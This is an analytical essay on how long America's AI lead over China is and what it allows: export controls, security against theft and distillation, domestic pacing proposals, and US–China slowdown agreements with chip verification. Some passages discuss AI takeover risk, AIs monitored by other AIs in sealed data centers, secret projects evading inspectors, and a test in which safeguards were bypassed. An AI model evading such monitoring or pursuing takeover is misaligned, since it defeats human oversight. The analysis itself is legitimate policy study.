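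Anthropic wants to reach the good version through more money for enforcement against chip smugglers, tighter controls on chipmaking machines, and an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted American chips in foreign data centers. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the data centers 369–22 in January, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The Commerce Department's November rule has since done some of what the bill would do. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

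Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement of export controls and an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 would double America's compute advantage in 2027. If one American lab's advantage over its Chinese counterpart also doubled, from Parrack's 3.5 times to seven, then by the square-root rule its research would be 2.6 times as fast as its counterpart's instead of 1.9 times. A nine-month lead would then allow a pause of about 24 months instead of 17. A two-month lead would allow a little over five months instead of a little under four, and a two-week lead would lengthen the pause by only 11 days.

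If nobody paused, the lead would grow by about 19 days a month instead of 14. Starting from a lead of six to nine months, America would be 12 months ahead within five to ten months, but it would not be 24 months ahead until the end of 2028 at the earliest. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the controls work fully from the first day and that Chinese labs gain nothing by copying. America also had a large compute advantage in 2025 and early 2026, but its lead shrank.

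Export controls work slowly because the chips already in China keep running. If the two countries were near parity, controls would do almost nothing to support a pause in the next few months, but they could determine which country pulled ahead over the following year or two.

Export controls have also let through more chips than Amodei expected. In 2025 he thought China could get tens of thousands of restricted chips but not a million, because a million would cost tens of billions of dollars. Yet 750,000 to 1.5 million restricted Nvidia chips appear to have ended up in China.

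### Protecting models from theft and distillation

If China steals America's best model, America loses whatever lead it has, so security matters most when the lead is long.

Lifland and colleagues warn that American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers. If the companies raced to superhuman AI, China might get it right after they did. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave America with a larger lead when it matters most.

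Suppose the security work takes three months and American labs stop improving their AI until it is done. If their research is 1.9 times as fast as China's, the pause uses up about seven weeks of lead. A nine-month lead shrinks to a little over seven months, but is much harder to steal. A two-month lead shrinks to less than two weeks, and a two-week lead is gone before the work is finished. A country with a short lead therefore has to improve its security while its labs keep improving their AI.

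Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that unauthorized distillation is illegal and to make it easier for American labs to share information about it with one another and the government. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei hoped for a statistical test that could show from two models' answers whether one was distilled from the other. He expected distillation to remain a problem, as cybersecurity problems do.

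Limits on distillation lose their value faster than the lead shrinks. A Chinese lab nine months behind can learn from many better models that are already on sale. But if American labs keep new models in-house for two months before releasing them, a lab two months behind can't buy access to anything better than its own, so these limits would hardly slow China near parity.

### Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions, including that the contest will be decided within about two years. Ding has heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away, and he notes that Amodei's date has moved from 2026–27 to 2028. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, export controls could do more harm than good by pushing China to build its own chip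 industry.

Since Ding wrote, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved toward 2027, which counts against his argument. One reader also complained that he barely considers that AI might speed up its own development.

Ding's second major objection doesn't depend on that date. Anthropic expects armies to use new AI abilities within weeks, but Ding has studied more than ten technologies as widely useful as electricity and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transportation and logistics. He also thinks China is worse than America at adopting technology, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, a few months' lead gives a country little usable power. But America would also lose little by using up its lead on safety, and a short Chinese lead would do limited damage.

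Anthropic and Ding disagree most directly about whether a long American lead makes AI safer. Anthropic argues that in a close race companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. In a CAISI test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs are less careful, but they aren't evidence that a close race is the reason.

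Ding doubts that a large lead is safer, and he quotes *Racing to the Precipice* in support. But the sentence he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not the distance between them. In the paper's model, a larger gap lets the leader take more precautions, which supports Anthropic's view. Ding has a stronger argument that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if an agreement would rely on devices inside the chips to verify compliance. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it.

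### Ways to slow American labs

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed four ways for the US government to slow down its own companies:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, including internal ones, for a limited time. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Limits on compute.** Companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. They have to publish the code and results of the safety research, so they gain little by passing off other work as safety.
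- **A waiting period.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum.

They suggest starting with the simplest option and working toward the limit on risk, which would be best if done well but needs more preparation. Along the way, the government would choose either the compute limits or the waiting period.

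Lifland and colleagues put America's lead at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted AI development, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Slowing down at home could therefore gain America a year or so at most. If China came close to winning, America could speed up again.

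The same rules would look very different with a shorter lead. The table shows rough calculations based on Parrack's estimate that an American lab has 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute. It also includes the 60–90 days Amodei wants in law and the 14 days Anthropic is trying out.

| Measure | Nine-month lead | Two-month lead | Two-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: time until China catches up | 17 months | Just under four months | Just under four weeks |
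| Limits on compute: time until China catches up | Almost three and a half years | Nine months | Nine weeks |
| 14-day wait: American labs' research AI compared with China's | Eight and a half months ahead | A month and a half ahead | Level |
| 60–90-day wait: the same comparison | Six to seven months ahead | Between level and a month behind | Six and a half to 11 weeks behind |
| Nine-month wait: the same comparison | Level | Seven months behind | Eight and a half months behind |

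The row on compute limits assumes, as Lifland and colleagues do, that the safety research also improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. An American lab would need almost 30% of its chips to match its Chinese rival's research, so at 10% its lead would slowly shrink. The longest time in that row is the least reliable, because China's chip supply would change a great deal over three years.

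The last three rows compare only the AI that each country's labs may use for research. America would still have better finished models and more chips, so a nine-month wait would not immediately end its lead. In late 2026 the wait would set America back only modestly, because AI at most roughly doubles the pace of progress then. At OpenBrain's multipliers, nine months separates an AI that speeds up research 3x from one that speeds it up 50x.

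With a long waiting period, companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for their own research. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage, because society would have longer to adjust. But Anthropic reports that Chinese labs already use American models to speed up their AI research. Unless American companies could shut them out, Chinese labs might use a new American model for research months before its developer was allowed to.

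The two options also slow AI at different stages. Most of the delay from fixed compute limits comes while AI is still relatively weak, though the authors would rather have the extra time later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety work. The waiting period delays the later stages more.

Under the limit on risk, the lead helps determine how much danger the government accepts. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which full-speed development takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. They think the limit could reduce this to about 40% while keeping America ahead. That averages roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. They concede that this is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that aviation regulators allow.

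The 1% limit also seems to be based on the assumption that it won't lengthen the 18 months. If the slowdown stretched them to 30, each company could take a risk of only about 0.6% a month. The proposal would relax the limit if China sped up. If China were nearly level with the US, the limit might have to rise toward 2.6% a month, which over 18 months adds up to the same 75% risk as having no limit.

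The authors were confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate coding, which they expected between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about starting right away, which some thought was clearly good on balance and others thought was neutral or only slightly good.

### Plan B, if China refuses a deal

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, recommends an agreement with China, which it calls Plan A. In December, Lifland explained how the AI Futures Project would try to reach that agreement and what it would do if China refused. He said America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should turn to Plan B only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race. Under Plan B, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing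 to China, while also trying to slow China down.

Greenblatt, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, used the same name in 2025 for a plan in which the US government secures one to three years. Today's lead would probably cover the low end of that range, but the high end would require a longer lead or much slower Chinese progress. Export controls are one way to slow China, and cyberattacks like those in *AI 2027* are another, but cyberattacks bring the countries closer to war.

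The size of America's lead determines how much it can slow down "without losing." With a nine-month lead, America could spend three months on failed talks and still have more than seven months of lead for Plan B. With a two-month lead, the same talks would leave less than two weeks. If the two countries were nearly even, America could not pause for three months without falling behind, and Plan B would mean racing at nearly full speed and relying on sabotage and export controls to gain time.

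### Amodei's essays and the six-week delay

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slowdown even though America's lead was well short of two years. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of AI agents could go wrong. He seems to have seen these as at least part of the evidence he had asked for in 2025.

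His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. He describes pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, not as halting training.

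The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, as Parekh (2026) recounted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. The companies' agreement matters because, with China six to nine months behind, a lab that paused alone would probably lose its place to an American rival before a Chinese one.

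In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants America to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

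The essay also announced the delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. Other research continued. A reader of the post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

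Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In calendar time, six weeks is also about a quarter of a six-month lead, the share he had suggested spending in 2025. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, presumably because a training run that starts in January can use most of what researchers learn in November and December.

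The three-day delay is therefore a serious commercial sacrifice but a very small slowdown. It is about 1% of a nine-month lead, 5% of a two-month lead and just over a fifth of a two-week lead. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. The security work could matter far more than the delay, since a single theft could erase America's whole lead.

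Anthropic also hopes that other companies will follow its example. Amodei believes that a company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices to attract employees and customers. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though a company can also do it from second place. He acknowledges that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit doesn't justify the speedup. In his view, Anthropic's example pulls other companies toward superintelligence as well as toward safety, and its safety practices are still woefully inadequate.

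### A gift to China?

On September 8, four days before Amodei's first essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the usual objection to a pause. The Center for American Progress reported him as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both routes. Inspections and release tests depend on a model having an owner who can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model that anyone can download. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

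The point about open models is fair, but it concerns commercial influence, not who builds the most powerful AI. Whether Leavy's worry about superintelligence is justified depends on how long the slowdown is compared with the lead. A nine-month lead leaves room for a pause of several months even if China never slows down, but if the lead were two weeks, Bessent would be right.

Amodei replies to the objection by arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei specifically asks for three chip control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

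Astral Codex Ten gave a more optimistic answer in November 2025, estimating that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would set America back perhaps 1–2% in a race where it had ten times China's compute. This is a good reply to people who oppose safety tests, but it doesn't settle the argument over pacing, because a nine-month waiting period or a 5% limit on research compute would set America back far more than 2%.

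Amodei's critics and supporters could agree on a condition for stopping. Lifland and colleagues would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This works only if America notices in time, which is feasible with a nine-month lead. Near parity, the usual uncertainty about China's internal models is larger than the lead, so America might notice too late.

### Whether a wider lead provokes a race

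Anthropic expects a long lead to make the competition less intense. It believes safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead, because China then has more reason to cooperate.

In *AI 2027*, America refuses a deal because it is winning, and a longer lead would probably make it even less eager for one. The same lead could make China less willing to accept lasting limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

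Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. *Please don't win the AI race* helps answer this by imagining the roles reversed, with China's public models about six months ahead and Americans unable to tell how much better its secret ones are. It argues that trying to win the race is a major blunder even if the winner's AI is perfectly obedient. In *AI 2027*, American officials already plan military strikes on Chinese data centers while America is two months ahead, in case China threatens that lead. There is little reason to expect the Chinese government to be more patient if it believed it was about to lose for good.

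There is some evidence that export controls and cooperation can coexist. The White House took steps in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although America had restricted chip exports since 2022. But China would give up very little for a hotline and much more for an agreement to slow down.

Security and defenses against distillation are the least provocative ways to widen the lead, because they deny China access to American work but leave it free to do its own. Chip controls limit China's own work, and they are most threatening when the two countries are close in AI capability. China would learn of new controls immediately but might not feel their full effect for a year. If it were two months behind or less, it might be able to win within that year, so the controls would give it a reason to race while its chips were still competitive. If it were nine months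 behind, it would have little chance of winning that soon. It is therefore safer to tighten controls early, while the lead is long.

A slowdown at home could make the controls look less threatening, since a country trying to crush its rival would be unlikely to hold back its own labs. Lifland wants an early pause partly for this reason. In November 2026 China received mixed signals. The US government restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad on the 19th, and on the 30th Anthropic announced its delay, which was the company's own choice rather than government policy.

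## Advice that does not need a lead: an agreement with China

If America and China slow down together, neither has to use up a lead, so the slowdown can last for years even if neither starts ahead. This is why the AI Futures Project now ranks an agreement with China above anything America could do alone. Near-parity would probably make an agreement easier to sign but harder to keep. By December 2026, the two governments had taken steps toward a hotline for AI incidents but had not agreed to slow down.

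### Why the scenario's authors put an agreement first

America's lead is probably six to nine months, far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small. If an American lab's research is 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's, America would need a lead of more than five years to pause for ten.

Kokotajlo had already called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path" in an earlier interview with Rodriguez.

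Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI also want an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If America and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so other countries would have to join too.

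Lifland would accept either the AI Futures Project's Plan A or the MIRI researchers' proposal, which he calls Plan S. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project sees only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it.

### Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040*, the scenario that describes Plan A, assumes that America makes wise choices. China and everyone else act in their own interests and cheat when it pays. In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and a forum post, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, adds details. The main steps are:

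1. Both countries declare where their AI chips are and stop training new models. They can keep using the models they have.
2. They take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can ensure that the chips go only to licensed buyers.
3. They track down existing chips, partly through sales records, and move them to licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
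4. Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers. Customers' conversations stay private. The weights stay secret too, because a hidden project could use them to catch up and anyone could remove a model's safeguards.
5. In the early 2030s, companies start training more capable models again, up to a limit that both governments raise at the same time.
6. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs about as good as the best human experts and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment. The AIs run in sealed data centers, watched by AIs from other companies and countries.
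7. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that they can align superintelligence, developers build it. If they aren't confident, the pause continues.

Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, so no world regulator is necessary. But the plan needs a way to limit the damage if the deal collapses. The world's stock of chips would keep growing during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a renewed race might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. It would therefore go much faster than the race the deal had stopped.

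One proposal is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new data centers in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy its chips first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Another option is to give each country a switch that disables the other's new chips. Either way, both countries would be left with roughly the compute they had when they signed the deal.

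Larsen, a co-author, thinks building these data centers is a good idea only if faster progress has large benefits, verification is reliable and the chips really would be destroyed. If any of these conditions fails, the new data centers make a collapse more dangerous.

Alexander gives three reasons not to stretch the slowdown over several decades. First, agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties between America and Russia lasted about 30 years, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. Second, a secret project running on the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed after a decade or more. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to afford the equipment to train a dangerous AI.

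Economic growth could also upset the balance. If AI let America's economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that both countries monitor.

### Plan S: stop and stay stopped

Plan S would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. They would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

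Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need roughly two to four years to reach the banned level, but only one or two weeks to reach the level that requires approval.

The plan also bans research into more capable general AI, though it acknowledges that such a ban is normally a bad idea. It includes the ban because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, one H100 chip could do work that once took 27, which is more than the 16 the agreement originally allowed, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

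A council led by America and China would run the agreement. Inspectors would have regular access to the chips, and each country would also use its own intelligence agencies. Checking the research ban would involve interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A country that cheated would face sanctions first and then, if necessary, attempts to disrupt its AI projects.

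| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| What both countries limit | At first all new training, later how capable new models may be | Large training runs and research into more capable general AI |
| Who checks | Auditors from both countries, helped by published research | Inspectors and each country's intelligence agencies |
| If a country cheats | If the deal collapses, both lose the data centers built since it began | Sanctions, then disruption of the cheater's AI projects |
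| How long it lasts | About ten years, or longer if alignment takes longer | Until alignment methods have a record of success, possibly decades |
| America's lead | Other countries' companies catch up | America gives it up |

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. A hidden project could also slowly overtake everyone else under Plan S, whereas under Plan A it would have to compete with legal projects that keep improving. The organization would prefer Plan S if an agreement could last and more capable AIs would add little to safety research.

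### How each country could check on the other

Each government would have to confirm that the other has no secret data centers and that its declared ones follow the rules. *AI 2027* lists four methods for checking this.

**Intelligence agencies** could look for secret training with spies, satellites and hacking. *AI 2027* considers this the weakest method because a country could hide a well-guarded data center. Scher and colleagues would help the agencies by adding sales records, data on electricity use and surprise inspections. 80,000 Hours reports that about 99% of AI compute is in data centers large enough to declare.

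Finding 98.5% of China's chips would be a big improvement on the present. If China has a tenth of the 100 million H100s' worth of compute that the AI Futures Project expected by the end of 2027, the 1.5% not found would equal about 150,000 H100s. Five to ten times as many restricted Nvidia chips appear to have already reached China despite export controls. But customs officers have never had the access to Chinese data centers that inspectors would have under Plan A.

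Secret training on scattered devices is a smaller worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, notes that the largest training run spread across different places has reached about 0.1% of the scale of the best models. It would take 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers to train one leading model, and nobody could arrange that secretly.

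**Switching chips off** is the most reliable method because an inspector can easily see whether a chip is running. It is also the most expensive. A cheaper option would let companies use their chips to serve customers but not to train models. This option isn't ready yet, and Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that could be added to existing data centers to enforce it.

**Monitoring hardware** could report what a chip is doing without revealing everything about it. In *AI 2027*, each chip sits in a sealed box with a monitoring device that both countries helped design. In reality, the technology is still in development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concluded that countries could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built hardware. Alexander expects that developing the technology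 for Plan A will take one or two years. 80,000 Hours estimates the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a group working on verification, describes a growing research field with pilot systems. The goal is to prove statements such as "these chips are running a model but not training one". Proving this in a pilot is much easier than proving it when a rival government has had months to tamper with the equipment. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first.

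**Lie detection** is the most speculative method. *AI 2027* says current lie detectors don't work well but superhuman AI researchers might invent better ones, which governments could use when asking officials whether they are cheating. Politicians would have reason to object. Plan S relies on ordinary interviews and whistleblowers instead.

Alexander estimated that the hardware would have been ready between late 2027 and late 2028 if work on it had started in earnest in December 2026. AI might be able to take over AI research before then. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for that was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, but in November the AI Futures Project forecast that it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. An agreement made in time might therefore have to begin with crude methods, such as switching off chips, and add better ones later.

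### What a secret project could achieve

*AI 2027* argues that a few hidden chips would do little harm because AI research needs so much compute. A secret cluster with 5% of the original compute would do research only about 5% as fast. By the square-root rule used earlier, however, it would be 22% as fast. The difference matters a great deal for the chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss:

| Secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips | If speed is proportional to compute | By the square-root rule |
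|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with using all the chips | 1.5% | 12% |
| Progress in a year, in time at full speed | Five days | Six weeks |
| Time to do three months' work at full speed | 17 years | Two years |

DeepCent, using all its chips, would need roughly three months to get from Agent-4's level to superintelligence. Alexander's figure of a decade or more for a secret project is closer to the proportional estimate. The square-root rule may not hold for such a small project, but if it did, a ten-year agreement that began at Agent-4's level would be very dangerous.

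This is a reason to make a deal before AI can do most AI research, while a secret project would still have much further to go. Scher and colleagues have another reason for stopping before that point. Once an AI can automate AI research, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as whether they train new AIs.

Even good monitoring produces evidence that people have to interpret. Officials would have to decide whether an unexplained use of electricity was an accounting error or a secret data center, and their governments might want different answers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedures for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how the two countries would see each other's research. If one of them disliked what it saw, they would talk and perhaps agree on a ban, but the plan doesn't settle what happens if they can't agree.

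### Whether parity makes a deal easier

In *AI 2027*, China wants a deal while it is behind, and America refuses because it expects to win. A simple calculation shows when each country would gain from signing. It assumes that each government values winning the race at 1, an equal share of the benefits at 0.5, and losing or a disaster at 0. Here w is America's chance of winning, and p is the chance that the race ends in disaster whoever wins. The calculation gives the deal a 15% risk of disaster, based on Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A.

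America gains from signing if 0.5 × 0.85 > w × (1 − p)

China gains from signing if 0.5 × 0.85 > (1 − w) × (1 − p)

| America's chance of winning | Risk of disaster above which America should sign | Risk of disaster above which China should sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | Any risk |
| 70% | 39% | Any risk |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | Any risk | 39% |

If each side has an even chance of winning the race, both gain from a deal as long as racing is more dangerous than the deal. If America is confident of winning, it should sign an equal deal only if racing is more likely than not to end in disaster. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI under current conditions, so by his estimate even a confident America should at least consider a deal. The decision therefore depends as much on how dangerous officials believe racing is as on how far ahead they are.

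A deal could also divide the benefits unequally. If America had a 90% chance of winning and the risk of disaster were 40%, America would gain from any deal that gave it at least 64% of the benefits, and China would gain from any that gave it at least 7%. Such a deal would be hard to reach in practice. Simon Goldstein and Salib argue that because China won't accept permanent second place, America must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

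Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman's point is strongest while America has a long lead, because America has less to give up near parity.

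But America might refuse a deal even if Chinese models matched its own tomorrow, because it has far more chips than China today. In the slowdown ending, America expects to pull ahead from a tie for the same reason. For a deal to happen, China would have to be close in chips as well, or both governments would have to be badly frightened.

*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* concludes the opposite, that a treaty would be harder to make if America lost its lead. In *AI 2040*, China signs partly because it is falling behind and would welcome an enforced tie. If it were already level, it would have less to gain. The calculation suggests that China's smaller gain matters less than America's greater willingness to sign, unless Chinese officials think racing is quite safe.

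Cheating is more tempting near parity. By the square-root rule, if the two countries started level, China would be six weeks ahead after a year of secret work with 1.5% of its chips. If America started six months ahead and China's full research effort were as fast as America's, the same project would take four years to close the gap. So a lead gives America more time to detect cheating, although parity is best for getting both countries to sign.

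Plan A can't rely on that extra time for long, because it deliberately lets other countries catch up. Even if America started nine months ahead, the monitoring would eventually have to work without that lead.

Leading powers sometimes restrain themselves. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons, but he points out that AI is much more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are. He also likens it to American-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project. On this view, signing a treaty would only be the beginning, and hundreds of officials would have to stay in daily contact.

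### Threatening sabotage instead

A country can also try to stop its rival without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried aggressively to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because each country would expect this, none would try. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, except that rivals act before the dangerous technology exists.

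Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat is believable because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A country could make the threat without trusting its rival or even being as advanced, so for a country that is behind, the threat could substitute for a lead.

In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent but don't stop it. A physical attack on a data center might stop it, but could start a war. If America were level with China, its officials would also have little time to decide whether a Chinese project was an ordinary training run or a bid for dominance. To tell which, they would need much of the information that inspectors would gather under an agreement.

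Sabotage also doesn't make AI safer by itself, because a country could stop its rival and continue with its own misaligned AI. At best, the threat of sabotage makes both countries more willing to negotiate or holds them to a deal they have already made. Plan A uses the threat to enforce a deal, and tries to avoid a war by threatening to destroy only new chips in third countries.

How much a country needs to threaten sabotage depends on what superhuman AI could do to an enemy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that superhuman AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, so it would have less reason to sabotage its rival.

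Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close the other side is. She thinks faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period. This is a serious objection to a slowdown that leaves both sides guessing, but a weaker one to Plan A, in which they see each other's research. Her argument also depends on the AI at the end being safe. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that the rush is already making developers cut corners.

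### What the two governments have done

Beijing's first reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown was hostile. He published his essay on Saturday, September 12, and by Monday the Chinese commerce ministry had called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The essay also asked America not to sell China advanced chips or the machines to make them.

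The state newspaper Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers who made similar complaints. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei accepts pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but openly wants to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

These are fair points about American good faith, and an American government that wanted a deal would have to answer them. But most of the published criticism was about the attempt to hold China back, so it doesn't show that China would refuse a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. The ministry was also responding to a company's chief executive, not to an offer from the American government.

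American skeptics also have reasons to distrust China, including the theft and smuggling described earlier. Plan A and Plan S both assume that each country will cheat if it can, but neither can protect against a government that openly leaves the agreement. America withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, and Russia suspended the last START treaty in 2023. The AI Futures Project also expects the leading American AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, because it would take away much of their power.

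On September 14, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming Trump–Xi summit. Its full headline advised against either counting on a slowdown or ruling one out. That month, the White House took steps to establish the hotline. On December 1, Lifland was still urging America to seek a slowdown agreement.

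The hotline could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit anyone's training or let either country inspect the other's chips. Still, Scher and colleagues recommend starting with small steps that build confidence and make AI development more transparent. As a next step, IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that America use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for dealing with rapid gains in AI capabilities, and prepare ways of verifying them. This wouldn't require either country to slow down yet.
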